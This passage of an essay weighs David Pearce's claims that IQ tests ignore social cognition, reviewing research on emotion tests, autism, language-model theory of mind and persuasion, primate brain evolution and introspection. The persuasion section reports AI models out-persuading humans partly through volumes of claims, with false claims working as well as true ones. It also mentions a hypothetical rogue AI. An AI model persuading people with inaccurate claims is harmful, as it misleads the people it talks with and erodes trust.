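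Researchers have mostly kept using the test without checking its validity. In *Construct Validity Evidence Reporting Practices for the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test*, Higgins and colleagues (2024) reviewed 1,461 studies that used it and found that 63% reported no evidence of validity under any of six headings, including reliability and agreement with other tests.

### Collective intelligence in groups

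Social ability might be easier to see in its effects on other people. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, put 699 people into groups of two to five and gave each group varied tasks, including brainstorming, visual puzzles and negotiating over limited resources. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, and the first factor explained about 43% of the variance, similar to the figure for *g* in individuals.

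A group's score on this factor correlated at only 0.15 with its members' average intelligence, but at 0.26 with their average score on the Eyes test. Groups in which a few people did most of the talking scored lower. The idea that a team of good listeners could beat a team of clever people became very popular.

The numbers don't support such a strong reading, because the study had fewer than 200 groups and sampling error could easily account for the difference between 0.15 and 0.26. Bates and Gupta (2017), in *Smart Groups of Smart People*, ran three further studies with 312 people and got nearly the opposite result. Individual IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups, and neither turn-taking nor the number of women helped. Credé and Howardson (2017) reanalysed the earlier data in *The Structure of Group Task Performance* and found little support for a general factor.

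Riedl and colleagues (2021) responded with *Quantifying Collective Intelligence in Human Groups*, a much larger analysis that combined 22 studies covering 5,349 people in 1,356 groups. They again found a general factor, and concluded that how a group works together predicts it better than its members' skill does. The size of the sample makes this the best evidence on the subject, but it isn't independent, since two of the original researchers took part. The measures of collaboration also come partly from the same tasks as the performance they are supposed to explain. A reasonable conclusion is that groups differ in general performance, and that individual ability and teamwork both contribute in proportions that remain in dispute.

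### Are IQ tests "mind-blind"?

Pearce writes that IQ tests disregard social cognition "altogether". This is nearly true. Hardly any subtests involve another person's thoughts, though the Wechsler tests, the most common IQ tests for adults, include a section on the reasons for social rules.

A test can predict an ability without containing any examples of it. Shape puzzles predict vocabulary, and IQ tests similarly predict emotional intelligence to a fair degree. David Wechsler, who designed the tests, thought that social intelligence was just general intelligence applied to social situations. The emotional intelligence data suggest an ability that overlaps with *g* but that IQ scores can't predict very accurately, which counts against both Wechsler and Pearce.

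Pearce could answer all of this evidence with his distinction between knowing facts about minds and grasping what another person's experience is like. He treats the second as a cognitive achievement. He grants that a sociopath may score highly on IQ tests and know perfectly well that his victims suffer, but he thinks a mind that fully represented another's pain could not inflict it wantonly. His model is mirror-touch synaesthesia, a rare condition in which people feel a touch or injury they see happen to someone else.

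If understanding requires this kind of shared feeling, then emotional intelligence tests don't measure it either, because a sociopath could pass them. But when Pearce complains that IQ tests lack ecological validity, he is concerned with how well people deal with each other in ordinary life, and they can do this well without literally feeling each other's pain. A surgeon, for example, may be better at comforting patients because she doesn't feel the incision herself.

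### The autism claim

Second, Pearce claims that IQ tests measure an "autistic" kind of intelligence. He asserts, without giving data, that the people who design the tests score abnormally high on autism questionnaires. He also writes that people with autism fail to understand other minds and cannot read their own.

If IQ tests measured a distinctively autistic ability, autistic people would probably do well on them. Yet among the autistic eight-year-olds whose scores American health authorities have, just under 40% have an IQ of 70 or below. *The Level and Nature of Autistic Intelligence* (Dawson et al., 2007) reported results closer to Pearce's view. Its 38 autistic children scored on average 30 percentile points higher on a test of abstract patterns than on a Wechsler test, although later studies found smaller gaps. A standard IQ test may therefore underestimate some autistic people, which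 fits poorly with the view that it was built around minds like theirs.

The belief that autistic people lack a theory of mind goes back to a small experiment. In *Does the Autistic Child Have a "Theory of Mind"?* (1985), Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith gave the Sally and Anne task to 20 autistic children, and 16 failed. Most of the children with Down's syndrome and most of the typically developing children passed, so low general ability did not obviously explain the failures.

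*Empirical Failures of the Claim That Autistic People Lack a Theory of Mind* (Gernsbacher and Yergeau, 2019) reviews the later research and argues that the original findings often failed to replicate. Many autistic people pass the tests, it argues, and non-autistic children with language difficulties fail them. It also argues that results from different tasks don't agree, and that the tasks don't reliably predict autistic traits or how people behave socially. These criticisms fit the wider evidence on theory-of-mind tests, which also shows problems that aren't specific to autism.

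Autistic adults score lower on these tests, on average, than non-autistic adults. *Patterns of Nonsocial and Social Cognitive Functioning in Adults With Autism Spectrum Disorder* (Velikonja, Fett and Velthorst, 2019) puts the gap in theory of mind at nearly one standard deviation. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, about one autistic adult in six would score higher than the average non-autistic adult. The gap is substantial but much smaller than the term "mind-blindness" implies, and part of it may come from the tests' demands on language.

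The sociologist Damian Milton, who is autistic, suggested in 2012 that autistic and non-autistic people struggle to understand each other because their experiences and ways of communicating differ. He called this the "double empathy problem". Researchers usually test only how well autistic people understand others, so they attribute the failure entirely to autistic people.

Experiments give this idea partial support. In *Autistic Peer-to-Peer Information Transfer Is Highly Effective* (Crompton et al., 2020), 72 adults passed a story along chains of eight people. All-autistic chains kept as many details as non-autistic ones, while mixed chains lost more. *Information Transfer Within and Between Autistic and Non-Autistic People* (Crompton et al., 2025) repeated the experiment with 311 people, and the three kinds of chain did about equally well. The larger study weakens the claim that mixed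 groups communicate worse. It also found no sign that autistic people communicate worse, which is the finding that matters for Pearce.

Pearce's argument is based on IQ tests omitting social ability. He could drop the word "autistic" without losing anything important, and the comparison with autism adds a contested theory about a group of people.

### AI systems that answer questions about minds

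Language models had begun to pass written theory-of-mind tests by 2023. For *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2024), Kosinski wrote 40 new false-belief tasks and gave a model credit for a task only if it also correctly answered the control versions, in which nobody held a false belief. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-old children.

Ullman argued in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023) that such successes could be shallow. One story in use at the time featured a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate", and GPT-3.5 correctly answered that someone who read the label would expect chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the popcorn was visible, the model gave the same answer.

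*Testing Theory of Mind in Large Language Models and Humans* (Strachan et al., 2024) made a broader comparison between models and 1,907 people. GPT-4 matched or beat people on tests of false beliefs, hints and misdirection, but did poorly at recognising a faux pas. Further tests suggested that it could work out that the speaker probably hadn't known the fact that made the remark awkward, but was reluctant to say so without proof. A low score could therefore come from caution, which the test was not designed to measure.

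Emotional intelligence tests were even easier for language models. In *Large Language Models Are Proficient in Solving and Creating Emotional Intelligence Tests* (2025), Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro gave six models five tests designed for people. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for human samples. ChatGPT then wrote new versions of the tests, which were about as difficult as the originals for 467 human participants.

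These scores show that the models contain a great deal of knowledge about emotions and about which responses experts consider sensible. People mostly acquire such knowledge by dealing with others, so it is at least some guide to how they behave. Models acquire it from text, including many advice columns, so the same score is weaker evidence of how a model will behave.

Gu and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the gap in *SimpleToM*. In one of their stories, a can of crisps contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. GPT-4o correctly answered more than 95% of questions such as whether Mary knew about the mould. It was right only about half the time about what the person would do next, such as pay for the can or report it, and about 15% of the time about whether the behaviour was reasonable. OpenAI's first reasoning model did considerably better on both.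 All these models are now well behind the frontier, so the figures are best read as evidence that a model can infer what someone knows but still fail to predict or judge their behaviour.

AI systems also seem weak at interpreting social situations in pictures. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored low on the social questions in Guo and colleagues' visual benchmark. A system can therefore score far above people on written emotional tests but far below them when it has to interpret a situation from an image.

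### AI systems in live interaction

In live interaction, the other person responds and may have different goals. *SOTOPIA* (Zhou and colleagues, 2023) had GPT-4 role-play bargaining and other social situations, and in the hardest ones it achieved its goals less often than people did. Meta's Cicero, a specialised system that combined a language model with a planning program, had already done better in a narrower setting. It finished in the top 10% of players in an online league of Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and frequently betray them. A later analysis, *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), found that Cicero won mostly through good strategy and was less persuasive than human players.

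The evidence on persuasion has since become much stronger. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with human persuaders across almost 19,000 conversations in four preregistered experiments. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI system for a median of about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers didn't tell them whether their partner was a person or an AI system. A control group chatted with an AI model about a non-political topic.

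The AI models shifted agreement by about 13 points more than the control conversation did. The human results, in percentage points, were:

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift relative to control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

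The debaters included four world champions. They chose the ten policy positions themselves, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for a top prize of £1,000. In the first two experiments, the average AI result was still better than the estimate for any individual human. Among people who began by opposing the position, 48% ended up supporting it after talking to an AI model, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

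Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool. It let them practise against the AI, see which of their own conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have said at any point. They wrote longer messages and made about 54% more factual claims, but gained only 1.0 point in persuasion, which could be due to chance.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Eighteen canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity increased donations by 6.6 pence over the control group, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased them by 21.3 pence. The widely reported "three times" is the ratio of these increases, and total donations differed by less. The canvassers were working by text, with strangers, and without the voice and physical presence they normally use.

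When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, a median of ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation after four and a half months.

### Whether persuasion shows social understanding

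Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI down and shortened its messages to match, it tied with the coached debaters (difference of 0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

The extra words apparently added factual claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. Accuracy hardly seemed to matter, since false claims worked about as well as true ones and participants could rarely tell when their partner was making things up. The correlation is based on only 13 averages, and the groups differed in other ways, but the experiment that restricted the AI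 is consistent with it.

This looks more like skill in argument than skill in personal connection. Human persuaders who said they had relied on stories, shared values or careful listening did no better than those who relied on facts. Donors rated the AI as more empathetic than the canvassers, but they also rated it higher on everything else they were asked about, which may only mean that it had convinced them.

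Experiments on personalisation are a more direct test, because a persuader who understands people should do better when it knows whom it is talking to. The results conflict. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025) found that GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents when it had basic facts about the other person, such as age and politics, and about as persuasive without them. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), a far larger study, found that personalisation added little.

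Persuasion probably still involves some understanding. Even the restricted AI equalled some of the best debaters in the world, although its conversations ran longer and it wrote roughly 350 words in each to their 280. A reply also has to address what the other person has just said, and a persuader who misread every objection would presumably do badly however many facts it knew. Researchers could test how much this matters by comparing an AI that reads its partner's messages with one that makes the same number of claims without reading them. If the second did nearly as well, persuasion would be poor evidence of social understanding in both people and machines.

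### Pearce's prediction about human cunning

Pearce expected machines to have poor social intelligence, and wrote in 2012 that a rogue classical AI would be "vulnerable to the low cunning of Machiavellian apes", meaning humans. *What Is Empathetic Superintelligence?* says more tentatively that this "may always" be true of old-fashioned AI.

He argued that people predict each other by simulating each other's points of view, and that a digital computer could not do this. It would have to treat a person as a physical object and calculate what the atoms will do, which would take longer than the age of the universe. People also react to predictions about themselves, which can make those predictions false.

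The persuasion results undermine the middle step of this argument. Language models influence people without simulating atoms and, if Pearce is right about consciousness, without experiencing anything. They have learned regularities from a vast record of people talking to each other. Pearce underestimated what machines could do with such regularities, though he allowed that crude ones could predict some human behaviour, that people might train neural networks to manipulate others, and that it was "probably safest to be agnostic" about whether machines would ever match human mind-reading.

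But his prediction was about how hard an AI is to fool, which is different from how persuasive it is. The participants in these experiments weren't trying to trick the AI, and the AI wasn't pursuing a goal of its own against their resistance. There is some evidence that models can be very gullible. *Project Vend* (2025) describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. Employees talked it into handing out discount codes and giving some products away. Anthropic suspected that training the model to be a helpful assistant had made it too willing to agree to requests. A rogue system might not be so eager to please, so the shop is weak evidence of how easily people could outwit one.

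## What human evolution says about social intelligence

Pearce's phrase "Machiavellian apes" alludes to the theory that primates evolved large brains mainly to deal with one another. If the theory is right, IQ tests leave out the kind of problem that did most to make people intelligent, which would help Pearce's case.

In *The Social Function of Intellect* (1976), the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey noted that apes can solve hard problems in a laboratory, but the wild gorillas he had watched in Rwanda seemed to lead easy lives, with food all around them. He suggested that their hard problems came from other gorillas. He compared social life to chess because a rival, unlike a plant, responds to an animal's plans. He also thought intelligence could keep increasing this way, because cleverer animals are harder opponents, so natural selection favours cleverness in their companions.

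Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten emphasised deceit, and called their 1988 collection of research *Machiavellian Intelligence*. In one well-known case, a young baboon watched an adult female dig up a root and then screamed as if she had attacked him. His mother chased her off, and he ate the root. We can't tell from anecdotes like this whether he understood what his mother would believe or had only learned that screaming near someone with food tends to get him the food.

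### How Dunbar arrived at 150

The anthropologist Robin Dunbar found a way to test the theory across species. He used group size as a measure of how demanding an animal's social life is. A group of 5 contains 10 pairs and a group of 50 contains 1,225, so the number of relationships grows much faster than the group. For the brain he used the neocortex ratio, which is the volume of the neocortex (the folded outer layer) divided by the volume of the rest of the brain. His calculation had four steps:

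1. He collected neocortex ratios and average group sizes for 38 genera of primates. (A genus is a group of closely related species.)
2. He took logarithms of both, because group sizes range from one animal to more than a hundred.
3. He fitted a straight line: log₁₀(group size) = 0.093 + 3.389 × log₁₀(neocortex ratio).
4. He put in the human ratio of 4.1. Its logarithm is 0.613, so the right-hand side is 0.093 + 2.077 = 2.170, which corresponds to a group of 148.

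People usually round this to 150 and call it "Dunbar's number". Because the slope is steep, a small change in the human ratio changes the estimate a lot, and a ratio of 4.5 would have given 203. The human ratio is also well above that of any other primate, so Dunbar had to extend the line beyond his data.

He then looked for human groups of about this size and found many, including hunter-gatherer communities and military units. *Structure and function in human and primate social networks* (2020) gives average sizes for personal networks, such as 154 people for Christmas cards, 144 for American wedding guests and 250 for email contacts. The overall average is 154, which is very close to the prediction. However, these figures count different kinds of relationship, and the number of wedding guests also depends on the couple's budget.

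Lindenfors, Wartel and Lind (2021), in *‘Dunbar's number' deconstructed*, repeated the calculation with more data. They also allowed for shared ancestry, because chimpanzees and gorillas are alike partly through inheritance and so aren't two independent pieces of evidence. Some of their results, from two standard statistical methods, are:

| Calculation | Estimated human group | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
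| Dunbar's original | 148 | 100 to 230 |
| Bayesian, neocortex ratio | 109 | 5 to 520 |
| Bayesian, neocortex and rest of brain separately | 69 | 4 to 292 |
| Least squares, neocortex ratio | 42 | 5 to 336 |
| Least squares, neocortex and rest of brain separately | 16 | 2 to 128 |

An interval of 4 to 292 covers everything from a small family to a large village, and Lindenfors and colleagues conclude that naming any one number is futile. Dunbar's much narrower interval probably describes the position of the average line across species, which researchers can know fairly precisely even when individual species lie far from it. It would therefore understate the uncertainty for a single species such as humans.

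Defenders of the social brain hypothesis reply that a single line shouldn't be fitted to all primates. *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited* (2026) argues that primates fall into distinct grades, with each step up placing more emphasis on demanding social skills. If so, the prediction for humans should come from the other apes. This is reasonable, but there are so few living ape species that a line fitted to them would be very uncertain too. The paper's new result is about the order in which bodies and brains grew, and the paper relies on earlier work to link this to social skills.

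Rejecting the number 150 doesn't refute the wider theory. Brain size and group size could be related across primates, but too loosely to predict group size for one species. *Why friendship and loneliness affect our health* (2025) reports that, in both humans and monkeys, individuals with more social contacts tend to have larger brain areas for managing relationships. But living among more companions could itself enlarge those areas, so this is weak evidence about evolution.

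### Fruit, leaves and the cost of a brain

In *Primate Brain Size Is Predicted by Diet but Not Sociality* (2017), DeCasien, Williams and Higham compared more than 140 primate species. Diet predicted brain size better than group size or mating system did, and fruit-eaters had about 25% more brain tissue than leaf-eaters of the same body weight. Fruit is harder to find than leaves, so foraging for it may require a better memory. Fruit also supplies more energy for the brain.

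Later studies mostly agree about diet but find more support for the social theory. *Why big brains?* (2021) found that diet appeared in every best-fitting model for primates, but also linked brain volume to two measures of sociality. *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution* (Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues, 2022) used a method that allows for slow adaptation, because a species that recently changed its diet may not yet have the brain size that suits it. Across 128 species, diet, mating system and group size together explained about a third of the variation in brain size that body size did not explain. Leaf-eating was associated with smaller brains, and more complex social systems were generally associated with larger ones.

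In that analysis, doubling group size, the measure Dunbar started from, was associated with brains 2.7% smaller, rather than larger, over the 73 million years the family tree covers. Grabowski and colleagues attribute this to lemurs and their relatives, and point out that mating system had already accounted for much of the effect of social life.

Dunbar and his colleague Susanne Shultz have argued that a richer diet makes a large brain possible, but that the benefits of group living explain why a species evolves one. The distinction is sensible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because a correlation between diet and brain size no longer counts as evidence against it.

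The result also depends on which part of the brain researchers measure. *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions* (2024) used daily travel distance to measure how hard foraging is and population density to measure social demands. Travel distance predicted the size of the whole brain and of both regions. Population density predicted the size of the frontal pole about as well as travel distance did, but predicted the size of the whole brain much less well.

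González-Forero and Gardner (2018) took another approach, simulating how a growing individual divides energy among her brain, the rest of her body and reproduction. In their model, a larger brain gives her skills for obtaining more energy. They varied the challenges she faced and looked for the mixture that produced human brain and body sizes. The best match was 60% ecological problems tackled alone, 30% ecological problems tackled with others and 10% competition between groups. Competition between individuals, the core of the Machiavellian account, was unimportant. Cooperation tended to make brains smaller, since she could rely on her partners' brains.

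*Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) presents a model that reproduces the brain and body sizes of seven human and pre-human species without any direct selection for brain size. In the model, brains evolve to be larger because they are genetically correlated with ovarian follicles that mature late in development. This correlation arises only if individuals face a challenging ecology and have something like cumulative culture, in which each generation adds to what it learned from the last.

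A close match between a model and the data shows that a set of conditions could have produced the human brain, but other conditions might also match. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025) responds that because human evolution can't be rerun as an experiment, researchers should model rival hypotheses and keep the ones that best explain the data. This seems right, but the comparison is only as good as the hypotheses it includes. The models so far provide a stronger argument against deceit as the main driver of human brain size than against social learning.

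### Learning from other people

In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of supplies in the Australian interior. The local Yandruwandha people lived partly on nardoo, a fern they prepared in a way that made it safe. Burke and Wills ate plenty of it without fully preparing it and died, probably because raw nardoo destroys vitamin B1. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich uses cases like this to argue that people survive mainly through knowledge they learn from others, which even clever individuals could rarely work out alone.

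In this cultural account, unlike Humphrey's, social ability is mainly useful for learning from other people. The psychologist Michael Tomasello emphasises cooperation, particularly "shared intentionality". Two people moving a table together, for example, share a goal and a plan, and each knows that the other does. He thinks this ability lets children acquire language, tools and eventually mathematics.

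*The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018) turns the account into a mathematical model. In the model, the benefit of storing useful information offsets the drawbacks of a large brain, whether animals discover that information or copy it. Larger groups have more knowledge to copy, so a species with large groups gains more from a large brain. Brain size and group size would then correlate even if no animal kept track of its rivals, so Dunbar's correlation isn't evidence for either theory over the other.

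*Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner?* (2021) compared the two theories in an experiment with children aged three to seven. The children watched a social interaction and could then either copy it or use what they saw to outmanoeuvre a partner for stickers. They mostly kept copying, even when it earned them fewer stickers. This favours the cultural account, though children may copy an adult in an experiment because they think they are supposed to.

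It is less clear how much individual reasoning matters. In an experiment by Derex and colleagues (2019), people in chains of five took turns adjusting the weights on a wheel to make it roll faster down a track, each passing their last settings to the next person. The wheels got faster, but people at the end of a chain understood the physics no better than those at the start. However, participants could see how fast each wheel went. People presumably need to reason more when a design's flaws only show up after years of use or in a serious failure, such as a bridge collapse.

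### Children and apes take the same tests

If humans simply have more general intelligence than apes, children should do better than apes on every kind of task. The cultural account predicts that young children will be ahead only on social tasks at first, and will use their social skills to learn the rest. *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) tested these predictions with 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees from African sanctuaries and 32 orangutans from a care centre in Indonesia. Each did the same 16 tasks over several days, for three to five hours in total.

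In the physical tasks, they had to follow a hidden reward as its container moved, choose the larger amount of food, infer from a rattle which cup was full, and reach food with a stick. In the social tasks, they had to copy a solution that an experimenter demonstrated, use a pointing gesture, follow someone's gaze and work out what a person was trying and failing to do. The average percentages correct were:

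| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical tasks** | **68** | **68** | **59** |
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causes and tools | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| **Social tasks** | **74** | **36** | **33** |
| Learning from a demonstration | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Others' goals and gaze | 65 | 40 | 36 |

These results fit the cultural account less closely than they first appear to. One task with three trials, learning from a demonstration, accounts for about two-thirds of the social gap between children and chimpanzees. Without it, the children lead by about 20 percentage points instead of 38. The children also weren't ahead on every social task, since all three species were about equally good at pointing to a cup to get a reward.

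Children and chimpanzees tied on the physical tasks overall, but they also differed widely on some of them. Chimpanzees did much better at using a stick (74% to 23%), and children did better at inferring causes from a noise (85% to 61%). Without the single stick trial, children score 80% on causes and tools and chimpanzees 63%. 90% of the physical tasks could be answered correctly by guessing, but only a third of the social ones could, and this tends to shrink the differences between the two groups on physical tasks.

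Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that humans may instead be better at understanding hidden causes in general, including the beliefs and goals that cause behaviour. The children's results on noises and shapes fit this explanation quite well. The study therefore supports the claim that young children learn unusually well from people more strongly than the claim that all their other abilities match a chimpanzee's.

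The most common objection is that the comparison was unfair to the apes. The children had grown up in ordinary families, and each had a parent in the room. The apes lived in sanctuaries, and a member of another species tested their social skills. In *The Mismeasure of Ape Social Cognition* (2019), Leavens, Bard and Hopkins argue that such studies confuse the effects of species with those of upbringing and test conditions.

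Herrmann and colleagues reply that earlier studies with these tasks found little difference between human and ape partners. The children were also shyer than the apes in a separate temperament test, and the apes' boldness had no relation to their social scores. These findings make it fairly unlikely that nervousness explains the apes' results, but they don't rule out upbringing. Herrmann and colleagues also mention that dogs do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks but better on social ones. People have bred dogs to live with them, so the social tasks may partly measure responsiveness to humans.

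The children's advantage may also have an indirect source. Moore (2025), in *Information-seeking in humans and great apes*, discusses Kliesch's proposal that the advantage begins with infants' helplessness. A young chimpanzee can explore by itself, whereas a human baby can't move far and spends its first months watching its caregivers. Evolution might then have favoured slow motor development and early curiosity, with children learning much of their social skill through experience.

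### General factors in animals

These averages don't show whether an ape or child that does well on social tasks also does well on physical ones. Herrmann's team tested this in 2010 with 15 of the tasks. Chimpanzees had one factor for spatial tasks and another that mixed physical and social tasks. Children also had a spatial factor, but their physical and social tasks formed separate factors. Pearce welcomes this result because it suggests that social ability is already distinct in very young children.

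This result may not be stable, however. *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) points out that the method required the team to decide in advance which tasks belong together, and that scores on some tasks hardly varied. *Chimpanzee intelligence is heritable* (2014), by other researchers, tested 99 chimpanzees on 13 tasks and found one general factor. About half of the variation in that factor was heritable.

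A newer study, *Individual Differences in Great Ape Cognition Across Time and Domains* (2026), gives a third answer. It tested 48 apes from four species repeatedly over a year and a half. Non-social tasks correlated with one another, but social tasks correlated neither with non-social tasks nor with each other. Theory-of-mind tests in people also largely fail to correlate with one another. Either social ability is several separate abilities or the tests measure it poorly, and a sample of 48 apes is too small to tell which.

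Burkart and colleagues use *g* for a general factor within one species and *G* for one that describes differences between species. The evidence for *g* is strongest in mice, where one factor typically explains 30% to 40% of the variation in test scores and predicts performance on separate tests of reasoning. Smaller studies report similar results in monkeys, dogs and birds.

*G* matters more for the question of whether different minds fit on one scale. In a comparison of 62 primate species, a single factor explained 65% of the variation in how often researchers had reported innovation, tool use, social learning, deception and the extraction of hidden food. Species that deceive and copy more also tend to use tools more, so social and technical ability seem to go together across primates. In a second analysis, which covered nine kinds of laboratory task, one factor correctly predicted 85% of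 the rankings between species. Together, these results are fairly good evidence that primates fit on one scale. But both analyses included species ranging from small-brained lemurs or monkeys to great apes, and a wide range of species makes a general factor look stronger.

When researchers compared 99 individuals from seven more similar species on 17 tasks, they found no general factor. Burkart and colleagues suggest that noise and each species' special skills hid one. They may be right, but they concede that a failure to find a factor can mean either that it doesn't exist or that the sample was too small. Negative results therefore don't weaken their view much, and small positive ones shouldn't strengthen it much either.

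Several commentators objected to treating a factor as something that evolved. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argue in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution* that general intelligence is a statistical abstraction and reveals little about how minds work or evolve. Arden and Zietsch (2017) raise concerns about ranking species on cognitive ability in *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*. Buskell and Halina object in *Domains of generality* that Burkart and colleagues use "general intelligence" in several senses that aren't equivalent. Thomson's model supports the first objection, since it applies to mice as well as schoolchildren.

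### From evolution to present-day minds

Even if the cultural account is right and natural selection favoured people who learned well from others, that wouldn't show that social ability is statistically separate from *g* today. Selection can spread an ability until nearly everyone has it, and it then hardly shows up in correlations between people. Toddlers typically copy demonstrations far better than chimpanzees do, but that doesn't show whether the adults who copy best have high or low IQs.

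Selection for social learning may have made social and general ability harder to separate. Burkart and colleagues argue that copying a skill also takes individual practice, so selection for learning from others improves learning in general. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) found some support for this in zoos. Sumatran orangutans, which are sociable in the wild, solved problems better than the more solitary Bornean species. Given an evolutionary history like this, we would expect social ability to overlap with *g*, as tests of emotional intelligence show it does in people.

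An ability's usefulness now also doesn't reliably show how it began. *Life history impacts on infancy and the evolution of human social cognition* (2023) points out that the benefits of modern institutions don't explain why our ancestors became more cooperative than other apes, because natural selection can't act on future benefits.

Social ability need not develop the way it does in humans. A child must attend to people before she can learn much of what they know, but a language model gets a large part of that knowledge from text, without following anyone's gaze. If Henrich is right that much of human ability lies in accumulated culture, a system trained on the written record of that culture could acquire much of that ability without an ape's evolutionary history. But people seldom write down how they follow a glance or notice that someone is reaching for a cup, so a model could learn a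 great deal about people from books and still lack skills that a two-year-old has.

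## Introspection as a tested ability in people and in AI systems

Pearce includes introspection in his account of intelligence, and Gardner's intrapersonal intelligence largely overlaps with it. IQ tests contain no questions about it. This omission is serious only if introspection is an ability, meaning that people can do it with some accuracy and some are reliably better at it than others.

*Introspection* is forming accurate judgements about one's own current mental states through some access that outsiders lack. A student introspects when she realises, halfway down a page, that she has been thinking about lunch. Introspection is easy to confuse with two broader ideas. *Self-knowledge* is any true belief about oneself, however one came by it. The student has self-knowledge if she learns from her exam results that she is weak at algebra. *Metacognition* is monitoring and controlling one's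 own thinking, which she does when she doubts an answer and goes back to check it.

Metacognition doesn't always require introspection. The student may doubt her answer because the question was long and full of brackets, and anyone looking over her shoulder could doubt it for the same reason. (Definitions vary. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, also count a system's knowledge about its own cognitive processes as metacognition.)

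### Reports with only one witness

If a patient says that her headache is worse than yesterday's, nobody else can check. Asking her again only shows whether she is consistent, and she could make the same mistake every time. Researchers therefore look for some fact that they can establish without her:

- They secretly control what affects her behaviour, then ask her what affected it.
- They ask how confident she is in answers that they can mark.
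- They ask an outsider to guess what she will report. If the outsider does as well as she does, her report may not have needed any special access.

These methods only work for mental states with consequences that someone else can observe. Nobody knows how to mark a description of nostalgia.

### Evidence that people get it wrong

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a stall where shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers picked the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly everyone denied its influence when the researchers suggested it.

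Nisbett and Wilson also compared participants in other experiments with outsiders who were given only a description of the situation. Both groups gave much the same explanations and made much the same mistakes. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people usually explain their own behaviour with the same theories they would use to explain a stranger's.

This conclusion is only about the causes of behaviour. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know many private facts, such as what they are paying attention to or what they plan to do. Some shoppers were probably also right to deny that position affected their choice, since a few would have picked the right-hand pair anyway.

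Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found that people sometimes explain choices they never made. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, they showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the photograph they had chosen and asked them to explain the choice, but in 3 of the 15 trials used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph. People noticed the switch at the time in only 13% of these trials, and in no more than 26% when counting those who later said they had suspected something. Some people gave reasons that applied only to the photograph they had rejected, such as the woman's earrings.

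This effect, called choice blindness, could partly result from poor memory for strangers' faces. But people who remembered their choice poorly could have said they weren't sure why they made it. They gave fluent reasons instead, so the effect is better evidence that people invent explanations than that they don't know what they prefer.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* (2008) that people are often wrong even about the experience they are having now. Most people think they see a wide scene clearly. If they look straight ahead while someone moves a playing card in from the side, they are surprised by how close to the centre it gets before they can identify it. Schwitzgebel also points out that a man can sincerely deny being angry when his wife can hear the anger in his voice.

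The card demonstration shows what people can identify at the edge of vision, which may differ from how that edge looks to them. Schwitzgebel has no independent record of anyone's experience, so he can't show directly that a particular report is false. He can still justify doubt, because the people who trust such reports can't check them either.

### Whether training makes reports more accurate

The psychologist Russell Hurlburt agrees that casual introspection is unreliable, but blames the way researchers ask for it. In his method, a participant carries a beeper that sounds at random a few times a day. She notes what she was experiencing just before each beep, and an interviewer goes through the notes with her within a day. Over several days, she learns to describe only that moment and leave out theories about herself.

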